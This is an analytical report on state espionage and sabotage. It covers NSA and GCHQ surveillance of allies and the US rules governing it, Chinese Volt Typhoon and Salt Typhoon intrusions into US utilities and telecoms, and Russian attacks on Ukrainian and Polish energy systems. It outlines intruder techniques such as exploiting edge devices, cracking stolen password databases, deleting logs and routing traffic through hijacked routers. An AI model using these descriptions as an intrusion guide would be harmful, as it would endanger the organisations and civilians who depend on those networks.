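- **International institutions.** The NSA and GCHQ eavesdropped on Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, and on members of the Security Council around the time of the Iraq crisis, according to Electrospaces. The NSA also spied on the EU's offices in Washington, as Der Spiegel's *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe* reported, and its German list contained a number at the European Central Bank.
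- **Regulators and aid organisations.** Statewatch's *GCHQ and NSA targeted charities, Germans, Israeli PM and EU chief* summarises press reports on a list of more than 1,000 British and American targets. They included Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, the heads of international aid organisations and an Israeli prime minister's office. The European Commission said such conduct would be unacceptable from strategic partners, "let alone from our own Member States".
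- **Energy companies.** The same list contained foreign energy firms. In September 2013 Brazil's TV Globo broadcast NSA training slides that named Petrobras, the country's state-controlled oil company, among the targets whose private networks the agency could enter. The slides did not show what it had taken.

### Spying for policy and spying for profit

After the Petrobras report, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged that American agencies collected economic and financial information. He denied that they stole foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies or gave those companies intelligence to make them more competitive. Washington relies on this distinction when it condemns China for stealing industrial secrets.

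In January 2014, Obama made the distinction between spying for national security and spying for commercial advantage a written rule. Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), allows agencies to collect private commercial information or trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote exempts "certain economic purposes" from that ban, such as identifying breaches of sanctions or trade rules, or detecting "government influence or direction" of a company.

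Petrobras fits within the footnote fairly easily, because Brazil's government controls the company and its plans are therefore also evidence of state policy. Nobody has published a document showing that the NSA gave Petrobras's secrets to an American rival. Brazil auctioned the huge offshore Libra oil field a few weeks after the report, and no American company joined the winning group. This is weak evidence in Washington's favour, because a company could also use secret information to decide not to bid.

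The American defence is harder to apply to Almunia's case. His office was investigating American technology companies, and the US government had an interest in the outcome. Officials who knew in advance what the Commission was thinking could have lobbied better for the companies without passing on any documents. No published document shows that they did so. The target appeared on a joint British and American list, so the American rule may not have covered all the collection. British law expressly allows GCHQ to work for the country's "economic well-being".

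According to the 2011 report on an intercepted conversation, Merkel wanted to press the American and British governments to accept a tax on financial transactions, which major banks strongly opposed. The NSA shared the report with Britain, whose government also opposed the tax. The report was ordinary diplomatic intelligence about another government's policy, but banks stood to gain if it helped defeat the tax.

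James Woolsey, a former CIA director, argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2000 that the United States spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts. He said it did not tell their American competitors about the bribes but complained to the government taking them. By his account, that government might then give the contract to another bidder, sometimes an American one.

The distinction therefore concerns who receives the intelligence and why the NSA collected it. It does not protect foreign companies from surveillance or prevent American firms from benefiting. The NSA seems to have mostly kept to it. Journalists searched a very large leaked archive and would probably have found some trace if the agency had routinely supplied companies with secrets. But only American officials can check a particular case, so Brazil or the European Commission has to take their word for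 it.

### The case for spying on allies

Allies disagree about important matters and do not always tell one another the truth. In 2002 the United States needed to know whether Germany would merely stay out of a war in Iraq or would try to organise opposition to it within NATO. A decade later, Germany's decisions on Greek debt could have damaged the American economy. Diplomats tend to hear what a government wants them to hear, but an intercepted conversation can reveal whether the government means what it says. This knowledge can also help the ally, since a government that understands its partner's limits is less likely to push it into a public quarrel.

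Great powers also spy on allies to detect sanctions violations and terrorism. Companies in friendly countries sometimes sell banned goods, and their governments may be reluctant to investigate. Some of the pilots who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg. Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee, told Der Spiegel that Germany became the agency's main target in Europe after the attacks because Washington did not trust it to notice such people.

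Defenders of spying on allies can argue that it is common. Obama's spokeswoman said the United States gathered the same type of intelligence as all nations. German newspapers reported in 2014 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had recorded calls by Hillary Clinton and John Kerry. Patrick Sensburg, a member of Merkel's party who led the German parliament's inquiry into the NSA, told a German broadcaster that intelligence services pursue interests, not friendships.

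These arguments justify spying on an ally when there is a specific question to answer, but they do much less to justify how the agencies chose many of their targets. The terrorism argument supports watching suspects in Hamburg, but not the chancellor. The table of priorities, at least in the version Der Spiegel described, did not include German leaders' intentions. The 35 leaders' numbers went into the system because an official had them to hand, and no one has explained publicly why the heads of aid organisations belonged on a list. Drake thought the agency habitually collected as much as it could. Collection was cheap, and the targets could not retaliate as long as it stayed secret.

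Senior German officials conceded in 2013 that American technical capabilities were in many ways superior to their own. Der Spiegel reported that some employees at Germany's domestic intelligence agency did not have a computer with an internet connection.

### What Obama changed and what remains

In a speech on 17 January 2014, Obama announced the directive PPD-28 and promised not to monitor the heads of state and government of close friends and allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. He did not say which countries counted as close friends and allies, and the government would decide for itself what was compelling. The promise did not cover ministers, advisers or officials, and it does not appear in the published directive. Obama also said agencies would keep gathering information about other governments' intentions.

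In late February 2014 Bild am Sonntag reported that the NSA was watching 320 prominent people in Germany, including the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, and had stepped up its interest in those around Merkel. *NSA listens in on the German chancellor's contacts* (Kreft, 2014) repeated the claim on a socialist website, but it rests on the newspaper's report alone. The reported spying would not have broken the promise not to monitor Merkel herself. A month later the White House said it would not monitor her, but declined to rule out spying on other senior Germans.

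The directive also required agencies to consider diplomatic and public sources before intercepting messages, and limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. Section 3 and a classified annex required officials to weigh the value of collection against the harm that exposure could do to foreign relations and other interests. Section 4 extended some privacy protections to foreigners. For instance, agencies could generally keep a foreigner's personal information only if they could keep the same kind of information about an American.

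In January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, the Director of National Intelligence rewrote the rules for setting intelligence priorities and removed every reference to PPD-28. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* notes that the new text no longer required officials to consider the consequences if surveillance were exposed. The director's office insisted that PPD-28 was still in force.

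President Joe Biden replaced most of Presidential Policy Directive 28 in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) left only section 3, the general provisions in section 6 and the classified annex in effect. The new order keeps the ban on collecting trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. It also lists understanding foreign governments' intentions as a legitimate aim, which leaves room to target an ally's leader. The NSA's 2023 internal rules allow collection only when it is necessary to advance an approved priority.

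On paper, much of this probably still holds in 2026. A president's directives stay in effect until someone rescinds or supersedes them, according to a guide by the Federation of American Scientists. In November 2026 American and European officials said that the agreement governing transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States remained valid, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The EU approved that agreement on the strength of Biden's order, so the officials' confidence suggests that the order is still in force. There is no similar evidence that Obama's promise about allied leaders still holds. It was a policy statement by a president who left office in 2017, and a successor could abandon it without telling those leaders.

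## Chinese intrusions into telephone networks and critical infrastructure

The US government says Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies to read messages that the companies carried for other people, much as GCHQ had done at Belgacom. It says they also entered water and power utilities, whose networks hold little that a foreign government would want to read. Western officials call the hackers in the telephone networks Salt Typhoon and regard their work as espionage. They call the main group in the utilities Volt Typhoon and believe it was preparing to cut off services in a war. The Chinese government rejects both accusations.

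Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusing side, but the target, the United States, had skilled investigators and legal power over many of the devices the intruders used. If any affected state can act as an outside check, the United States should be able to.

### How Volt Typhoon gets in and stays

Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments first publicly described Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley 2026), a study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the group's intrusions on Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021. The group probably started earlier, because CISA and its partners reported in February 2024 that some of its footholds were at least five years old.

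The agencies found that the group followed much the same sequence each time. Before breaking in, the hackers studied an organisation's network, its security measures and the habits of the people who run it. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login could have set off an alarm.

The group usually enters through a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall, a router or the gateway that lets staff connect from home. These devices must be reachable from the internet, and their owners are often slow to update them. The group exploits zero-days as well as published flaws that owners have not fixed. At one organisation it probably came in through an unpatched firewall, on which somebody had also left an administrator's account details.

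With an administrator's password, the hackers can move through the network like legitimate users. They copy its central database of accounts and try to crack the passwords on their own computers. From then on they rarely need malware, because they use tools already installed on the network's machines, and they delete selected log entries to hide what they did.

Once inside a network, the group does very little. The agencies found that it returned to the same organisations for years, mainly to check that its access still worked and to steal up-to-date passwords. It probably copied the account database from three servers belonging to one victim over four years.

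The hackers also hid where they were connecting from by sending their traffic through home and small-office routers they had infected with malware called KV Botnet. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices controlled remotely, and this one consisted largely of Cisco and Netgear routers too old to receive updates. A utility checking its logs would see a connection from an American household. The last leg of the route was also inside the United States, where the law restricts what the NSA may collect.

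In some networks the group got close to operational technology. The agencies saw it try manufacturers' default passwords on such equipment. In one confirmed case it moved into a control system and could have entered another.

One known victim was the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, which the FBI alerted in November 2023. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, reported that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days. They had taken data on operating procedures and the layout of the power grid.

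### From access to purpose

No published order from Beijing explains these intrusions, and no government has reported that Volt Typhoon switched anything off, so American agencies had to infer the purpose. Spies have little reason to enter a water company's network, and even less to return for years just to keep their passwords current, but both would make sense for hackers planning to shut off the water.

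The victims' locations led officials and researchers to suspect a link to Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Guam has large American air and naval bases that would support any defence of Taiwan. The telecommunications company Lumen, whose Black Lotus Labs researchers followed Volt Typhoon for three years, reported in *Silent Train* (2026) that the group's targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. All three states have military bases, satellite operators or transport hubs important to American operations in the Pacific.

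In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months later CISA, the NSA and the FBI had high confidence that it was prepositioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology. They were less certain about what China would do with the access, saying only that they were "concerned about the potential" for disruption in a conflict. Canada thought the direct threat to its own infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, while Australia and New Zealand said that theirs could be vulnerable to similar activity.

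In 2024 the agencies cited industry reports that the hackers collected passwords and studied networks but did not take other data. Mike Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, has since seen them steal documents about military operations and network structure. He told Zetter (2026, *Silent Train*) that the group seemed to be combining espionage with prepositioning. Zetter also notes that for years officials called the group extremely sophisticated but gave little evidence for it.

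Lumen's list of victims includes defence contractors, government agencies and universities that do military research. Any intelligence service would want to spy on these, so the argument based on the victims' low intelligence value applies only to some of them, chiefly the utilities. Even a small utility may give spies a way into a larger organisation, and CISA noted that some victims provided services to such organisations.

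These objections weaken the claim that Volt Typhoon did nothing but prepare for sabotage, but they do not explain why anyone would test passwords on a utility's control equipment. The finding that China was acquiring the means to disrupt American services therefore seems sound. It is much less certain that China's leaders would use those means, since armed forces prepare for many wars they never fight, and the United States has also prepared access to foreign networks. China might also want Washington to know about its access to American networks, hoping that fear of blackouts at home would keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan.

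### What China says

China's foreign ministry denies that the state is behind Volt Typhoon. In 2024 the country's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of reports that blamed a criminal gang seeking ransom. It argued that American agencies and security companies had invented the link to China to win budgets and contracts. The centre also accused the United States of disguising its own hacking as other countries' work, citing a leaked CIA tool that could hide the origin of malware.

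The motive it describes is plausible, since agencies and companies gain money and business from a frightening opponent. But a gang that wanted ransom would be unlikely to stay silent in a network for five years. The leaked tool also has little bearing on the case, because Volt Typhoon uses little malware. However, the Americans have not published all their evidence.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Wang Lei, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, had come close to admitting the campaign at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. When American officials complained about the intrusions into civilian infrastructure, Wang linked them to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning. His remarks were indirect, and the account comes from the American side. The Chinese embassy responded by accusing Washington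 of smearing China. If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Taiwan explanation, because it does not depend on inferring a motive from the choice of victims.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers first reported that Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of several of the country's largest carriers. The White House later counted at least nine. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice-president, and of staff on Kamala Harris's campaign.

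Salt Typhoon entered phone carriers, a conventional intelligence target, for the data that flowed through them, whereas Volt Typhoon entered utilities and took little. Salt Typhoon had probably been active for years. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* traces web domains associated with the group, or with a second group whose infrastructure overlaps with it, back to May 2020. In August 2025 the NSA and its partners warned of Chinese state hackers in telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks around the world. Phone, travel and hotel records together could let an intelligence service follow a person from country to country.

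The hackers also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can listen to a customer's calls once a judge approves. Anyone who breaks into the systems that handle these orders may learn whom the FBI is watching, including which Chinese agents it has discovered. The Washington Post reported that hackers from China who broke into Google's network around the end of 2009 also reached a database of surveillance orders.

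A state that requires wiretap access wants it for its own police and intelligence services, but a private company has to keep everyone else out. An intruder with the right login can use a wiretap system as easily as a police officer can, so such a system doesn't fit the NOBUS idea that some weaknesses are too difficult for others to exploit. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used interception functions built into Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Greek investigators later suspected the United States. A similar problem arose when another party took over the back door in Juniper's equipment.

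The wiretap law was not to blame for everything Salt Typhoon took. Carriers keep call records for billing, and an intruder deep in their networks could have found them without touching the surveillance systems. It is also unclear from published accounts how many conversations the hackers heard through those systems and how many by other routes. But the law gave them something extra to steal, which was worth more to a foreign intelligence service than to almost anyone else.

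In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the carrier from reading a message. The FBI had complained for years that such encryption also blocked its investigators.

The American response was less consistent after that. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, ruled that the 1994 law obliged them to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership. The Trump administration also dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major breaches, before the board had finished investigating Salt Typhoon, according to Just Security. A congressional inquiry later found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the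 United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Taking away the routers

The United States has fought these campaigns mainly through takedowns, in which the FBI gets a court order and disables the networks of hijacked devices that the hackers hide behind. In December 2023 it sent commands to hundreds of American routers to delete the KV Botnet malware and cut them off from the people controlling them. Restarting a router undid some of the protection, so owners still had to replace their routers.

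The operation hurt Volt Typhoon but did not remove it from networks it had already entered with stolen passwords. In March 2024 Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said the government was "still finding victims" and had used AI to uncover some of the breaches, according to IT Brew's *NSA says US still finding victims of Volt Typhoon's espionage campaign* (2024).

In September 2024 the FBI took control of Raptor Train, a much larger botnet used by a third Chinese group, Flax Typhoon. It had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide. Lumen had seen activity from the network against military, government, university and telecommunications targets in the United States and Taiwan. The American government said that the Beijing company Integrity Technology Group ran the botnet, and imposed sanctions on the company in January 2025.

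Agencies from the United States and six other countries published a new warning about the company in October 2026. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) describes how hackers the company supported stole email and passwords from organisations in North America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The software flaws highlighted in the summary have identification numbers from 2014 to 2023, so much of the activity could predate the takedown, and the warning does not necessarily mean that the company recovered from it.

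In July 2025 Kristina Walter, who led the NSA's work with private companies on cybersecurity, told a conference in New York that Volt Typhoon had been "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure, The Record reported. But the cybersecurity company Dragos found in its annual report that the group had continued to attack American utilities through 2025 and was still active, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos also warned that investigators might never find some of the breaches.

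### Silent Train

On 28 October 2026 Lumen described a second system that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide, which its researchers call Silent Train. The first, KV Botnet, was a standing network of infected routers. With Silent Train, the group hijacks a few devices, links them into a chain, uses the chain to enter one target and then discards the chain. According to Horka in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), the hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and a session lasted about four hours on average. They then removed the traces.

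Lumen notified hundreds of victims over the three years. The resulting investigations uncovered four confirmed zero-days and one likely one, mostly in products that companies use to manage many computers or networks from one place. A hacker who controls one of these products may be able to reach all the customers of the firm that runs it. Cisco's researchers separately linked malware that steals keys from a Cisco network product to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network*. This supports Lumen's account, which otherwise rests on the work of Lumen itself, a company that sells security services.

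Lumen first saw consistent activity on Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network in November 2023, shortly before the FBI acted against KV Botnet, and saw more after a second disruption. The group had therefore already built a replacement when it lost the KV Botnet routers, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, presents Silent Train as a response to the takedown. Microsoft and the Five Eyes had exposed the group by then, so publicity may have prompted the change, but Lumen's evidence does not settle this.

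The group still uses ordinary botnets. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, reported in June that JDY, a network linked to Volt Typhoon, had doubled in size. JDY searches the internet for vulnerable devices within hours of a new flaw being announced, and most of the hacked devices in the network are in the United States.

Walter's statement and Lumen's findings are partly compatible. The agencies may well have removed the long-lasting footholds they knew about, but a group that can enter for four hours, take fresh passwords and leave does not need to stay in a network all year. Lumen had been helping government agencies with its findings, so the NSA probably knew about Silent Train when Walter spoke. Walter may have meant only that the hackers had failed to remain hidden in the networks where investigators found them. This would be a success,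 though a narrower one than the statement suggested, and Dragos's findings make even that narrower claim doubtful for some utilities.

### Whether any of it deters China

In August 2026 the FBI acted against another group, QTFY. The Justice Department (2026) said that its members worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, and that its victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate. Its tools included QScan, which found and infected devices such as home routers and cameras, and QTRouter, which sent hackers' traffic through them. Greig (2026) reported in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* that the main users were China's Ministry of State Security and the PLA. Beijing denied the claims (Tech Times UK, *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies*, 2026).

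Both tools stopped working when the FBI seized the fixed web addresses that their programmers had written into them. Silent Train has no such weak point because, as Horka said, "there isn't one network to take down". The FBI had been investigating QTFY since 2018, so the group had operated under investigation for about eight years by the time of an attack on the Senate in 2026.

The seizures did not take away QTFY's staff, customers or knowledge. According to Uren's *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026), the company had a database of nearly a decade of internet scans, which it used to pick targets when a new flaw appeared. Uren supports the takedowns but expects Beijing to keep using botnets because they are so useful. QTFY also supplied others. Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes a "quartermaster" that provides several groups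 with shared means of finding targets and hiding traffic. Disabling such a supplier can interrupt several campaigns at once, although its customers can look for another.

Exposure has helped particular victims. Hundreds of organisations learned that they had intruders, and manufacturers fixed flaws that the hackers had been using. Volt Typhoon also had to work harder to stay hidden, which made it more difficult to find.

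There is little sign that exposure changed China's aims. After three years of warnings, indictments and takedowns, Volt Typhoon was still entering the same kinds of network. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that American operations disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity, and that efforts to deter its cyberattacks have not changed its behaviour. Bamber and Shelley also list the Volt Typhoon campaign as continuing. Nobody can know whether China would have done more without the American response. It has not used its access to cause a blackout, which could be because it fears retaliation or because there has been no war.

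The penalties have been light. Washington has sanctioned Integrity Technology Group and a Sichuan company that it linked to Salt Typhoon. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid endangering a trade truce with Beijing. The 2015 US–China pact dealt with the theft of commercial secrets and did not prohibit either campaign. Ferren and colleagues recommend sanctions, export controls, joint measures with allies and more attacks on the hackers' infrastructure. They expect China to keep finding ways in even if Washington does all of this.

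## Russian attacks on power grids and other civilian services

Western governments accuse China of preparing to disrupt other countries' infrastructure and Russia of having already done so. Since 2015, hackers whom these governments link to Russian intelligence have blacked out parts of Ukraine, wiped computers at companies around the world and shut down Ukraine's largest mobile phone network. In December 2025, hackers also attacked power and heating plants in Poland, a NATO member. Russia denies involvement in any of these attacks.

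Researchers attribute most of the attacks in Ukraine to a group they call Sandworm, which the United States and Britain identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU.

### The 2015 blackout

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes the first attack in detail. From about March 2015 the hackers emailed Word and Excel files to staff at regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Opening a file and enabling its macros installed malware called BlackEnergy. The hackers collected passwords and logged in as employees to cross from the office network into the one that controlled the substations. They stayed for more than six months and learned how three companies, each with a different control system, ran their grids.

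On the afternoon of 23 December, they took over the operators' workstations, locked the staff out and used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect a substation to its power lines. They hit all three companies within half an hour of one another. At least 27 substations went offline, and about 225,000 customers lost power. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, puts the figure at around 230,000 people. The number of people affected may be higher, since a household usually counts as one customer.

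The hackers then tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers and corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They had also arranged for the backup power in one company's own buildings to fail. Thousands of automated calls jammed a call centre, so customers could not report the blackout or find out what was happening.

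The companies switched to manual operation, and crews restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. Two months later, all three companies were still running their networks under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low but thought the companies would rate it as high or critical.

Much of the public evidence comes from the victims. An American government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently examine the technical evidence, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services almost immediately. The American government did not add its own attribution to the CISA alert until July 2021, nine months after US prosecutors charged GRU officers over the attack.

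### Kyiv, 2016

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation belonging to Ukraine's national grid operator lost power. The outage cut Kyiv's electricity consumption by about a fifth for more than an hour, according to *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. Engineers again switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos.

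In 2015 people had opened the breakers themselves, but this time the hackers planted malware to do it. ESET, which named the malware Industroyer, found that it could directly control a substation's switches and breakers, and called it the biggest threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet. Dragos, which named it CrashOverride, warned in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the malware's makers had built it as a framework they could use against grids in other countries.

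Automated malware could let a few people attack many substations at once, but in 2016 it caused a smaller blackout than hackers had caused by hand in 2015. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on the malware, calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what it could have done.

The hackers may also have intended to damage equipment. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Slowik later argued, in a reassessment reported by SecurityWeek, that the blackout was meant to be only the first step. Engineers would hurry to reconnect the power, the relays would not respond to a fault, and the current could damage equipment that takes months to replace. Dragos notes that the attempt to disable the relays failed. Slowik inferred the plan from the malware's design, and nobody has published the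 attackers' orders.

Dragos had high confidence that the group behind the 2016 attack had direct ties to Sandworm.

### NotPetya and the 10 billion dollar estimate

Many Ukrainian companies used the accounting and tax program M.E.Doc. In the spring of 2017 hackers broke into the small firm that made it and hid a back door in its updates. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, which spread by itself using EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the NSA, and passwords it found on infected computers. With these passwords it could also reach computers that had Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue, if they shared a network with one that lacked it.

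NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries, hospitals, airports and power companies, then spread through the internal networks of multinational firms with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and ports around the world could not process its containers. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, also reported an attack on the day of the outbreak.

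The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is more than $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, Donald Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in Wired. The White House did not publish its method or a breakdown. The largest losses that companies reported were $870 million at the drugmaker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building materials firm Saint-Gobain and about $300 million at Maersk. Adding the losses at the food company Mondelez and the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser brings the total to roughly $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion depends on what officials assumed about thousands of other victims, so it is safer to treat the figure as an order of magnitude. Even the reported losses would make NotPetya one of the most expensive cyberattacks known.

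The choice of M.E.Doc suggests that the attackers were targeting Ukraine. They may not have intended the damage elsewhere, but they released a program that spread automatically and could not recall it. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Dmitry Peskov, the Russian president's spokesman, called the accusation groundless and part of a "Russophobic" campaign.

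### Disruption alongside an invasion

About an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that made customers' modems unusable. Thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity. Viasat eventually shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

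The Ukrainian armed forces used the service, and Britain said they were probably the main target. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. Six months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect on the military had been limited, because its units relied mainly on landlines, with satellites as a backup. He may have known more by then, but Ukraine also had an interest in appearing resilient.

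In April 2022 Ukrainian officials and ESET found a new version of the Industroyer malware in the network of an electricity company. The hackers had set it to run on the evening of 8 April, and officials said it would have cut off power to about two million people. The defenders removed it in time. An early Ukrainian notice to partner governments, which MIT Technology Review obtained, stated that nine substations had gone offline. Ukrainian officials later said this information was preliminary and there had been no outage.

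In the next known attempt, Sandworm succeeded in tripping breakers at a Ukrainian substation on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began its mass missile strikes on the grid, according to a 2023 report by the security company Mandiant. The hackers had apparently had access to the control system for up to three months. They gave the commands through the system's own software, so they did not need specialised malware like Industroyer. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people lost power, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hackers added to the blackouts that missiles were causing that day.

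The attack on Kyivstar affected far more people. On 12 December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of the mobile operator's servers and computers, leaving some 24 million subscribers without service, many of them for days. Air raid sirens and card payments failed in some places. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been in the company's network since at least May and had destroyed its core. He blamed Sandworm. A group called Solntsepyok, which Ukraine considers a front for the GRU, claimed responsibility. Vitiuk thought the armed forces were not badly affected because they did not depend on consumer phone services.

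In January 2024 a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv left about 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which described the malware, did not attribute it to a known group. In March 2024 Sandworm attacked energy, heating and water facilities in ten Ukrainian regions to increase the effect of missile strikes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm*. The group was still wiping computers at Ukrainian government bodies, energy companies and logistics firms in 2025.

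### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, published its findings a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

The wind and solar farms connected to the internet through a device that required only a password, and much of the equipment behind it still had the manufacturers' default passwords. The hackers destroyed the controllers that let the grid companies monitor and operate the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought that the hackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

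At the large heating plant, investigators found signs of intruders from March 2025 onwards. The intruders had stolen passwords and studied the plant's industrial systems, but CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the people who attacked the plant in December. The attackers launched a program to wipe the plant's computers, but security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers changed the program slightly and tried again the same day, but failed again.

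CERT Polska thinks an AI language model probably wrote much of a second wiper, which the hackers used against the manufacturer. The wiper's unusual method of overwriting files seems to have been meant to save time, but it was slower than overwriting everything.

Investigators took over three months to understand what had happened at another, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down on the morning of 29 December. Maintenance was under way, so the managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the hackers got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its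 equipment. The team knew of no earlier attack by this route. Muncaster (2026) reported the findings in August in *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN*.

Operators restarted the smaller plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the hackers had stopped physical equipment, so early statements that the attack caused no disruption were not entirely accurate. The hackers also erased the evidence as they left. The incident might have been recorded as a contractor's error if the country's response team had been weaker or if 30 other attacks had not happened the same day.

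Officials have given conflicting accounts of the danger. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in January that critical infrastructure had never been under threat, while one of his ministers said that Poland had come very close to a blackout. The British government later claimed that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That is close to the number of people who get heat from the large plant, and CERT Polska's analysis does not suggest that the attack on the wind and solar farms could have cut power to so many.

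### Sandworm or the FSB

In January 2026 ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the wiping program and the hackers' methods strongly resembled those of earlier Sandworm operations. It noted that the attack came almost exactly ten years after the 2015 blackout. Dragos also linked the attack to Sandworm.

CERT Polska disagreed. It found some similarities to Sandworm's tools, but considered them too general to support an attribution. The hijacked servers and routers that the hackers used were better evidence, and they largely matched the infrastructure of a different group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Dragonfly or Berserk Bear. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had also taken part.

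Western governments say Dragonfly works for the FSB. On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states attributed the attack on Poland to Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. The British magazine Holyrood lists Static Tundra and Dragonfly among the centre's other names, so the governments' attribution matches CERT Polska's. The governments did not publish their evidence. In June ESET still attributed the wiper to Sandworm with moderate confidence, as the Polish site Interaktywnie reported in *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* (2026).

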